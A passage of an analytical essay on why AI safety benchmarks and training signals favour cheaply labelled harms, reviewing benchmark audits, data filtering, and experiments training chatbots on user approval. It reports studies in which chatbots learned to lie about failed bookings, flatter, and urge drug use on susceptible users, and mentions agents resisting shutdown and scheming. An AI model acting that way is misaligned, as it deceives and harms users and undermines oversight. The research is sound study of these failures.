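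The team also found that in 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is the share of responses that pass or fail. In 143 (68%), the model gets one prompt and gives one reply. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and just 14 of those justify their levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. A yes-or-no verdict on a single reply is about the cheapest label available, and it can't detect a harm that builds up over months. But researchers also like this format because it is easy to automate and makes models easy to compare, so its popularity doesn't prove they were trying to save money on labels.

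Pass rates also hide how large each harm is. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse harmful requests by how often real users make such requests. They illustrate this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and with WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT interactions. Their main table mixes up the figures for sexual and violent content, so the last column here is a recalculation from the values in their appendix:

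| Category | Refusal rate | Share of user queries | Unrefused requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | about 11,500 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | about 1,200 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | about 69 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | about 11 |

The refusal rates all lie between 80% and 98%, but if the model refuses everyday requests as often as test prompts, it would let through about a thousand times as many sexual requests as self-harm requests. Many explicit stories harm nobody, though, and one bad reply to a suicidal user could matter more than all of them. A developer who looked only at the refusal rates couldn't tell how many people each kind of failure affects or how badly.

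Reading until no new patterns appear is a good way to find out what kinds of benchmark exist, but it doesn't produce a representative sample, and Yu and colleagues call their exact counts indicative. Their search terms named bias, fairness and privacy but not dependence or persuasion, which may have tilted the sample towards established topics. The bigger limitation is that their headline count sorts benchmarks by how well people understand the risk, so it doesn't show how many benchmarks cover each harm.

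### Gender, jobs and habit

An older review, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), did count evaluations by harm. It covered more than 200 evaluations of generative AI systems, published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. The team, from Google DeepMind, searched academic databases, policy organisations' websites and the documents that companies release with their models, then sorted the evaluations into six areas of risk.

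The "representation and toxicity" area, which covers stereotypes and offensive content, had 95 evaluations. The team found very few on malicious use, socioeconomic and environmental harm, or harm to human autonomy, the area closest to dependence on a chatbot. The 95 were also narrow, since about 23% of them measured whether a model associates certain jobs with men or women, and six measured nothing else.

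Rauh and colleagues attribute this narrow focus to the reuse of earlier work. Two datasets from 2018, Winogender and WinoBias, tested whether software could work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. Gender and occupation were a sensible focus for that problem. Other researchers then used the datasets as general tests of social bias in language models. OpenAI borrowed the idea to examine its image generator DALL-E 2, and later teams who wrote new tests for image models still focused on gender and jobs.

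Label cost helps explain why this kind of test spread, because software can score the answers without annotators. Habit is a better explanation for why the tests stayed with gender. Replacing "woman" with "Muslim" or "pensioner" in a template takes almost no work, yet the team found that religion, age, disability, nationality and class received much less attention. Label cost also doesn't easily explain the limited published coverage of malicious use, because an annotator can easily tell whether a model agreed to write a phishing email. Companies may have tested for such misuse without publishing the results.

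The team gives several other reasons for the pattern. People took up language models quickly and widely, which may have drawn more safety research towards text. The review found only four evaluations of audio output and none of video. Developers on tight deadlines also reuse whatever tests are available. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper used a modified version of a 2019 sentiment test, DeepMind's Gopher paper added more prompts, and Google later used the Gopher prompts to test PaLM 2. AI practitioners also prefer automated benchmarks because these are familiar.

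The review describes human raters as typically slow and expensive. Few evaluations studied people using AI or its effects on society, but such studies were more common for autonomy and socioeconomic harm than for other areas. This may be because a transcript alone can't reveal these harms, so researchers have to pay for better evidence, or because the researchers who care about these harms come from the social sciences, where such studies are normal.

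The review covered only English-language publications and stopped in 2023, so it leaves out more recent work. It also counted each evaluation once, whether that was a small set of prompts or a large study of users.

### How exam questions came to cover manipulation

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", and a Code of Practice lists abilities and tendencies that they should consider. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how well existing benchmarks cover that list, counting individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. It used six benchmarks, mostly ones that leading companies report in their own documents, and an AI judge that marked which of 22 abilities and tendencies each of the 194,955 questions tests. On a sample of 597 questions, the judge's agreement with human experts, measured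 by kappa, was 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

The labelling was therefore fairly reliable, but the choice of benchmarks largely determined the result. MMLU, a multiple-choice test built from academic and professional exams, supplied 115,700 questions. BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, supplied 58,492. Together they make up 89% of the total, so any percentage of questions mostly reflects these two tests. BBQ accounts for about 96% of the questions on bias. When Prandi and colleagues gave each benchmark equal weight, the share of questions on bias fell from 29% to 17%.

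The team also grouped the abilities and tendencies under four broad risks. "Harmful manipulation" came out with 88% coverage, while cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control each had less than 2%. The 88% is a sum of five counts:

| What the questions test | Questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination (stating false things as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Handling images, sound and other media | 9,502 |
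| Misalignment with human values | 813 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Total | 171,846 |

Only 642 questions, 0.3% of those in the study, test manipulation itself. The judge counted most MMLU questions as tests of hallucination because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement, so an ordinary chemistry exam question can count towards the coverage of manipulation. Most of the "media" questions are plain text that mentions something visual, such as a diagram, and most of those on human values are about ethical theories. The sum also counts a question twice if it has two of these labels.

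Including hallucination and bias makes some sense, because a manipulator can use falsehoods and stereotypes. But a model could answer every exam question correctly and still manipulate people, just as an accurate news story on Facebook could discourage people from getting vaccinated.

Here, proxies with cheap labels clearly make a diffuse harm look well covered. Exam questions come with answer keys, while finding out whether a chatbot has gradually shifted someone's beliefs takes an experiment with people. A company that relied on the 88% figure could think it had tested thoroughly for manipulation when it had mainly tested general knowledge. By Goodhart's law, training a model to do better on those questions might not reduce manipulation at all.

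Prandi and colleagues also found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication or automating AI research. They call this a critical blind spot, but four of their six benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, not safety. The finding shows that the benchmarks companies most often cite in public are poor evidence about these risks, though other tests may cover them.

### Commercial incentives and closed data

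Research papers are another place to look for neglected harms. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. They used keywords and a language model to classify 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Separately, they searched titles and abstracts for keywords on high-stakes uses and risks of deployed AI, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation.

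They report that only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones dealt with these topics. The 4% is 67 out of 1,527 corporate papers on generative AI of any kind, counted by giving each institution credit for its share of each paper's authors. Most of those papers have nothing to do with safety. The team also gives the proportion of papers on each topic that counted as safety research. If those proportions hold for the companies, roughly 30 of their 250 or so safety papers, or about one in eight, covered these topics.

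The search keywords are another weakness. The medical ones are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could miss a paper about a chatbot giving patients bad advice. The keywords for effects on behaviour include "addictive", "persuasion" and "sycophancy", but not "dependence" or "companion". Strauss and colleagues found six corporate and sixteen academic papers on behavioural effects, none of which covered addiction or relationships with AI. The true numbers are probably somewhat higher.

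The team argues that companies have financial and reputational reasons not to investigate or publicise problems with their own products, since the findings could put off customers or help people who sue. It also blames a preoccupation with existential risk, which draws attention to the model itself and away from how companies sell and deploy it. The team points out that outside researchers can't study deployment because companies don't share their usage logs. It doesn't blame label cost.

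Lack of data is a good explanation for the gap in academic research, but it can't explain the gap in corporate research. Companies have the logs, so if access were the main obstacle, they should publish proportionally more on deployed AI than universities do, but they publish less. They may be doing this research and keeping it private. Google DeepMind has reportedly slowed its publications to protect its competitive position.

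The paper's figures allow a rough check on the role of commercial incentives. Labeling hallucinations and labeling misinformation both require someone to establish what is true, so the labels should cost broadly similar amounts. But hallucinations make a product worse for the people who pay for it, while misinformation mostly hurts others. Papers on hallucinations and other errors make up 1.6% of the corporate total, twice the academic share of 0.8%. Papers on misinformation make up 0.5% of the corporate total, about a third of the academic share of 1.5%. This pattern fits commercial incentives better than label cost, but it is suggestive at best, because the corporate figures rest on only 24 papers on errors and 8 on misinformation, and the misinformation keywords also include spam and phishing.

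Data access and label cost overlap as explanations, because the need for context and long records is part of what makes a label expensive. Nguyen and colleagues had to rely on 114 donated conversations, while OpenAI could run an AI judge on 3 million. The same label can be unobtainable for a university and cheap for a company, so any measure of label cost has to specify who is paying.

Strauss and colleagues come close to the label-cost argument when they discuss evaluations. They observe that every item in a test "must be labeled in advance", which limits the test to things researchers already know how to measure. They use this to explain why tests miss new risks, but don't ask whether some risks cost more to label than others.

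### What newer benchmarks have added

Coverage has improved most for AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) identifies 40 agent-safety benchmarks from April 2023 to March 2026. Two were from 2023, and growth was sharpest in 2025.

Six of the 40 are mainly about autonomy and human control, an area where the Bench-2-CoP study found almost no coverage. RepliBench, for example, tests whether an agent could copy itself onto other computers. Another benchmark tested whether 13 models would interfere with being shut down, in more than 100,000 trials, and xAI's Grok 4 did so in 97% of its trials.

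Of the 40 benchmarks, 28 use fixed rules to decide whether the agent behaved safely. Software can check whether an agent deleted a file or sent money to the wrong account, so each further label is almost free once someone has built the simulated workplace. This partly supports the claim about cheap labels, since most of the new benchmarks test things a computer can check. But building the simulated workplaces cost money, and concern about the potential severity of the harm seems a likelier motive than cheap labels for testing loss of control.

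None of the ten risk categories in the review covers users becoming dependent on an AI, partly because Li and colleagues excluded tests of chatbots that only produce text. The first author assigned the risk categories and used three language models to look for mistakes, which the team acknowledges does not replace a second human coder.

A harm with several benchmarks may still be poorly measured. Li and colleagues tested twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings don't agree at all and 1 when they are identical. W was 0.10, which is no evidence of agreement. Some disagreement is reasonable, since the benchmarks cover three different risks, and a model that refuses criminal requests may still follow malicious instructions hidden in an email. Results can also depend on small details. In one benchmark on scheming, where agents covertly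 pursue goals such as self-preservation, removing a single tool cut the scheming rate from 59% to 3%.

Newer general suites also include social harms that older ones left out. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide AI risk into 94 dimensions, including psychological manipulation and flattery. Nearly all of the 22 models they tested did well on older concerns such as hate, sexual content and privacy. The models did much worse on social manipulation, autonomous agents and scientific misuse.

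Tong and colleagues think this is probably because researchers defined the older risks first and scrutinised them most, so examples of them are now well represented in training data. That is close to the claim that models improve on the harms for which developers have labels. But the team tested finished models and did not examine any company's training data. The tests for newer risks may simply be harder. Risks that were defined early are also not always cheap to label. Companies worked on hate speech early, even though annotators often disagree about it.

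Manipulation now also has its own tests. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, combined 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks to score 18 models on the four EU risks used in the Bench-2-CoP study. Seven of the nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had their lowest safety score on manipulation, the risk that had appeared to have 88% coverage in 2025. Scores from different benchmarks aren't on a common scale, so these results alone don't prove that companies neglected manipulation.

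Manipulation was also hard to test consistently. To stop models from relying on memorised questions, the team reworded each item and placed it in new scenarios. A human rater then checked whether a sample of the new versions still tested the same harm. Overall, 83% did, but the rate was lowest for manipulation. A persuasive message can become harmless when the audience or setting changes, whereas a request for a nerve agent recipe is dangerous however someone phrases it. Test designers may therefore need to have manipulation items rechecked after each rewrite, which would add to the cost of testing.

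### Comparing cost, severity and coverage for each harm

None of these studies measured label cost, severity and coverage for the same list of harms. A study that did so could test the weakest version of the claim, that cheaply labelled harms get more effort, at least as far as testing is concerned. It would need four things:

- A list of perhaps 30 harms, drawn from incident reports, clinicians and surveys of users. A list taken from existing benchmarks or content policies would leave out neglected harms from the start. The harms should also be about equally broad, because splitting hate speech into ten types would make cheap and expensive harms hard to compare.
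- The cost of labelling each harm to the same standard. Researchers could give annotators real conversations and record the money, expertise and time needed to reach, say, a kappa of 0.7 with a panel of experts and people affected by the harm. For delayed harms, they would have to add the cost of following users over time. They would also need separate figures for companies and outsiders.
- An estimate of severity from people who don't know how many benchmarks each harm has. It should combine how many people the harm affects with how badly it affects them.
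- The number of benchmarks whose designers set out to test the harm. Each benchmark should count once, however many questions it has, and proxies should count separately. Exam questions would then add nothing to the coverage of manipulation.

The severity estimates would be the hardest part, but Yu and colleagues have shown roughly how to produce them. They built a small benchmark on teenagers' mental health, taking severity levels from a clinical assessment tool and the prevalence of each problem from a survey of American students. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short of a "good" response 12.5% of the time. The estimated potential harm was still about 14 times greater for the OpenAI model, mainly because the team put ChatGPT's share of teenage users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. An AI judge scored the replies, but even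 this small benchmark needed some expensive labels, because an expert checked 30 of the replies. The judge matched the expert on 77% of them.

If label cost matters, then among equally severe harms, those with expensive labels should have fewer benchmarks. Commercial incentives and habit could produce the same pattern, so the study would also have to record how much each harm hurts paying customers and how long researchers have known about it. Comparing some pairs of harms could help to separate these explanations. For example, gender bias and religious bias cost about the same to test with a template, so a difference in coverage between them can't be due to label cost. Comparing hallucination with misinformation could similarly help to test the effect of commercial incentives.

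The existing counts group harms too coarsely to test whether labeling cost is related to coverage. With 30 harms, a correlation between the two would have to be stronger than about 0.36 to be statistically significant by the usual test. With the six risk areas that Rauh and colleagues used, it would have to exceed 0.81, so a real but moderate relationship would probably go unnoticed.

Past work on a harm can be the reason its labels are cheap today. To allow for this, the study could estimate what labelling would have cost before the first benchmark appeared, by having annotators work without the guidelines and tools that came later. It could also check what happened first for each harm. If researchers took existing simulated workplaces and tested whatever they could check automatically, label cost probably determined the choice. Severity is the more likely cause if they built the workplaces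 because they were already worried about agents escaping human control.

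## Experiments on training models with cheap feedback

Experiments can show what a model learns when developers optimise a cheap signal in place of the harm they care about, which counting benchmarks can't. Researchers can train a model on the cheap signal and then pay for a better judgement of the result. They have done roughly this with word lists, toxicity scores and users' approval. These studies test whether effort aimed at a cheap proxy protects anyone. They can't show that cheap labels attract effort, because the researchers didn't observe how any company divides its budget.

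### A word list applied to the web

Researchers at Google used a list of banned words to clean C4, a collection of web pages they used to train the language model T5. They started from an April 2019 copy of part of the web and deleted every page that contained any word on the list. The list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where a mistaken match removes one suggestion rather than a whole page.

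A filter that deletes any page containing a listed word would delete a clinic's long guide to contraception for using the word "sex" once. It would keep a page arguing that some ethnic group is subhuman if the author avoided the listed words.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without the word list to see what it had removed. The filter had deleted about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. Deleted pages averaged roughly 1,400 words and punctuation marks, compared with 430 for the pages that stayed, probably because longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word. The team sorted 100,000 deleted pages by topic and found that only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, law, religion and infant care.

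C4's word-list filter removed 42% of the pages that appeared to be in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The dialect labels came from a model trained on tweets, which may treat some of the listed words as signs of a dialect and so exaggerate the gap. The list also wasn't the main reason C4 contains so little African American English. That dialect makes up 0.07% of the pages, and by the same estimates it would have made up only about 0.11% without the list.

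The filter was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. The team read a small sample of the deleted pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. So most of these pages were the kind of text the list was meant to catch, but the filter also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

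This was an audit of a dataset, so it doesn't measure what a model loses by training on the filtered text. But the filtering did affect T5's vocabulary, which came from the filtered pages and has no entry for "sex", so its tokenizer splits the word into "s" and "ex".

More recent work suggests that the problem isn't limited to one old list. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering methods they found, in *What Are They Filtering Out?* The filters reduced harmful content, but they also reduced the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

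### Training against a toxicity score

A classifier that scores whole passages should make fewer mistakes than a word list, and it costs almost as little to run. Google's Jigsaw unit trained one such classifier, Perspective, on online comments that people had labeled for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language likely to make others leave a discussion. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested how far a developer could lower the Perspective scores of a language model's text, and whether people would agree that the text had improved.

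The team, from DeepMind, began with a model of 1.4 billion parameters trained on C4. They tried three methods, alone and combined:

- Deleting training documents with high Perspective scores and training the model again. The strictest version kept only 22% of the documents.
- Generating up to four continuations of a prompt and returning the first that a second toxicity classifier considered safe.
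- Steering the model's internal calculations towards low predicted toxicity as it wrote.

They then gave each model sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark and generated 25 continuations of each. With the original model, at least one continuation scored as toxic for 87% of the toxic openings and 44% of the harmless ones. Combining all three methods cut these figures to 8% and 1%.

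Human raters agreed that the models had become less toxic, and their average ratings broadly matched the automatic scores. Training against a cheap label can therefore reduce the harm the label records, at least when the label is fairly good.

However, the scores became much less informative after the strongest interventions. Most outputs that Perspective still scored as very likely to be toxic were harmless according to the raters. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the outputs that Perspective scored as toxic from the model with the strictest training filter.

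Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic outputs and 2% of harmless ones. If a fifth of all outputs are toxic, about 8% of its flags are false alarms. If training reduces the toxic share to 0.5%, that figure rises to about 82%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. A developer who keeps optimising the score at that point will mostly be removing harmless text.

Welbl and colleagues also measured how filtering the training data affected the model's *loss*, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actors and actresses almost equally well. Filtering made it worse at both, but more so for actresses. The original model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than sentences about European Americans, yet filtering increased loss more for Hispanic Americans than for any other ethnic group. Loss also rose more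 for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), a parallel study that used harmless tweets, found the same difference between dialects.

Perspective would not have helped a developer notice this damage, and relying on it might have made the damage worse. When the team prompted the strictly filtered model with tweets, Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the African American English prompts and 14% of the White-aligned ones. Human raters found similar, very low levels of toxicity for both dialects, though they rated only 100 samples from each. A developer who relied on Perspective's scores would see a reason to filter more, which would make the model even worse at African American English.

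The models in this study only continued text and were tiny by current standards, so the size of these losses is weak evidence about modern chatbots. The same kind of error also occurs in models trained to refuse requests, such as Chehbouni and colleagues' GPT-2, which refused nearly all safe prompts that mentioned African Americans.

### Training on simulated approval

Users give thumbs-up ratings for free, so they are the cheapest human judgements a chatbot company can get. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot might learn from these ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, the team treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up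 and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both groups, and collected new conversations.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight or a restaurant, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted to hear that these were fine.

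A model will unsurprisingly learn to encourage theft if every user rewards it for that. The team therefore made most of the therapy users reward good advice and only a minority reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to identify and encourage them, while giving the others sound advice. This won approval from both groups, whereas treating all users the same way would have lost the approval of one.

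The chatbot could tell the groups apart because it was given notes about each user. One comparison used a version trained with 10% of such users. In it, a restaurant owner had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and could barely stay awake at work. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, it told him to take a small hit. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it suggested exercise or meditation.

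The chatbot could learn whom to target even when the notes did not mention vulnerability. In another version, the population was split evenly and the notes differed only in that one group liked red and the other liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the red group even faster. When neither the notes nor the opening messages indicated the user's type, the chatbot had to work it out during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with the susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

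Standard safety tests mostly failed to detect this behaviour. The team ran two sycophancy tests and RealToxicityPrompts, the benchmark from the DeepMind study. Scores often stayed the same even for chatbots trained with only susceptible users, and the scores of the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users matched those of the original model. The tests don't include the users whom the chatbot had learned to exploit, so they were unlikely to trigger the behaviour.

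Adding labels for other harms didn't solve the problem either. When Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data made up as much as 75% of the training mix, the chatbot's harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell, but its benchmark scores improved. Using an AI judge to discard harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and started discouraging users, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge missed many of these replies even though the team had told it that the user couldn't see the tool's errors.

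The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it. It doesn't show how many real users would, since the team chose the 2% figure and wrote the instructions for the simulated raters. Some settings were also contrived. When the chatbot talked someone into a risky choice, such as gambling, the simulation made the choice turn out well, which raised later ratings. But the pattern recurred in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model.

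*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) extends the idea to models that compete for simulated customers, voters and social media audiences. Small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception, disinformation and harmful rhetoric. Some of the increase depends on what counts as harmful, because the study treats populist language as a sign of misalignment while accepting that populism can reflect genuine public feeling.

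### Approval from real users

Meta has run a similar experiment on real people. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can respond to a message with a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same reward weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for predicted hearts (0, 0.1 and 0.3).

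Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. The models became more cheerful, and strong optimisation led to repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly.

Helpfulness and safety, as scored by the reward models, both fell as the weight on hearts increased, and helpfulness fell further in the more aggressive version. The team's summary nevertheless describes the 28% increase as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The heart predictor also tended to give lower scores to appropriate refusals, since few people send a heart after a refusal. Filtering such cases out of its training data made little difference, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

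None of these three rewards could detect dependence. The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot one to two weeks later, which the team interpreted as long-term satisfaction. But people who are becoming dependent on a chatbot also come back. Hearts were especially common in conversations about bonding with the AI, where this ambiguity matters most. We can't tell from the experiment whether the extra hearts came from people who were better off.

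*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later paper on a commercial chatbot, gives a less favourable account of user signals. It reports that models trained to predict thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often ignored a clarifying question and rewarded the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. This rewarded flattery, the fault OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update became known for. After one experiment with direct training failed, the developers kept predicted thumbs-up only as an additional score for ranking candidate replies.

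That decision counts against the idea that companies will optimise whatever feedback is cheapest to collect. But the faults they noticed were visible in the replies and made the product worse. If optimising a proxy pleased users while slowly harming them, a company would have much less reason to look for a problem.

Some evidence suggests that real users approve of conversations that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning that the conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. In one pattern, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and appeared to send them. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

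Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies didn't reliably discourage disempowerment either, and sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

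This fits the simulated results but is weaker evidence about cause. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a single transcript rarely reveals what a person believed or did afterwards. People who click a rating button may differ from those who don't, and nobody asked the same users to rate the conversation again a month later. Some users may like leaving decisions to someone else and would still approve of the conversation on reflection.

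### Rating an answer after its consequences

One way to improve a cheap rating is to let people see what happened before they give it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a simulated shop to test this. The method works as follows:

1. A program creates three products, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot sees all the details. The customer has to ask about the features.
2. A language model plays a customer who must have one particular feature, such as an 8K screen. It questions the chatbot, then buys a product or leaves.
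3. The customer does this with two chatbots and chooses the better service. With immediate feedback, it chooses straight after the purchase decision. With hindsight feedback, it first learns whether the product it bought has the required feature.
4. The researchers train a chatbot on 10,000 of these choices.

They also calculated how much each customer really benefited. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. In one example, the customer needs an 8K television, and two are available, at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77. A third television costs $1,010, but its resolution isn't listed. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that this one had an 8K screen, and the customer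 bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television.

With Llama-2-7B as the chatbot, training on immediate feedback produced near-perfect satisfaction (0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1) but an average true benefit of −0.71, meaning that customers would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. Training with hindsight produced lower satisfaction (0.41) but a positive true benefit (0.18).

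The team then had 200 people shop with two chatbots based on a newer model, Llama-3-8B:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is most relevant to the cost of labels. A company that compared these chatbots by asking customers immediately would have found almost no difference between them, and might have released the one that left most buyers wanting to return their purchase.

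Immediate ratings fail here because they depend on how the customer expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can inflate that expectation. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so lying no longer raises the rating. This is why even a crude simulation helps. When Liang and colleagues predicted outcomes with the small chatbot's own model instead of one ten times larger, true benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

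Even with hindsight, customers can judge the chatbot only on what they get to see. In one failure, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks a customer needed, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them. The customer bought it, found that its racks were adjustable, and had no way to learn that the cheaper model had them too. The new label had removed the reward for lying about the product a customer buys, but not about the others. Showing customers the details of every product would remove that reward too, and simulated customers did better when the team revealed everything.

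The study has other limits. Participants chose from prepared questions, spent about five minutes on the task and lost no money of their own. A language model provided all the training feedback. Its preferences matched those of the human majority in all ten scenarios where the team compared them, but that is a small sample, and each scenario involved a simple purchase.

Delayed harms would be much harder to handle this way. The team proves that feedback from a limited period of hindsight approaches the ideal as the period gets longer, provided that later outcomes count for less than earlier ones. The period needed depends on how much less they count. If each day counts 1% less than the day before, a month of hindsight leaves out about 73% of the total weight, and six months still leaves out about 16%.

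Developers can simulate the later consequences of a chatbot's answers instead of waiting for them, but the simulation has to include the right consequences. In the shop experiment, a computer generated the products and could look up whether a television had an 8K screen. There is no such record of how months of conversation with a chatbot will affect a particular person. If a simulator never predicted dependence, the hindsight ratings based on it would leave dependence out. Checking the simulator's predictions would require following real users for much longer than the 28 days of the OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial.

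## Sycophancy and emotional reliance in deployed chatbots

ChatGPT's recent history is better evidence of when a company acts on a harm than experiments, which can only show that training on approval goes wrong. OpenAI has described both a failure and the tests it added afterwards. Sycophancy is visible in a chatbot's replies, but *emotional reliance*, OpenAI's term for an attachment to the chatbot that damages someone's relationships, well-being or obligations, can take months to develop. If expensive labels delay work on a harm, OpenAI should have been slower to test for reliance than for sycophancy, and might have tested for neither until people were visibly hurt.

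### An update that users liked

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see a problem, so it changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

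The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals OpenAI already used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The model had passed OpenAI's usual checks. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and the company's published rules for its models discouraged the behavior. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

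The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem. Its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had recently trained the model to earn, so a good result partly just confirmed that the training had worked.

The remaining check was the expert testers, who talk to each new model before release. Some of them thought this one felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers despite their unease. The experts' judgement was vague, and it counted for less than a cheap measure with a clear result. Price wasn't the problem, since OpenAI had already paid for the experts' judgement.

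Labels for sycophancy weren't especially expensive either. Researchers had described the fault years earlier. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* cites papers from 2022 and 2023 that observed chatbots tend to echo users' beliefs rather than tell the truth. The title of the 2022 paper, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, indicates that researchers could produce tests of this kind cheaply by having models write them. OpenAI could have afforded to run one on GPT-4o, but the result might not have stopped the release, because such tests mostly missed what Williams and colleagues' chatbots had learned.

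After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which is much harder to measure than a thumbs-up.

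### The price of testing for dependence

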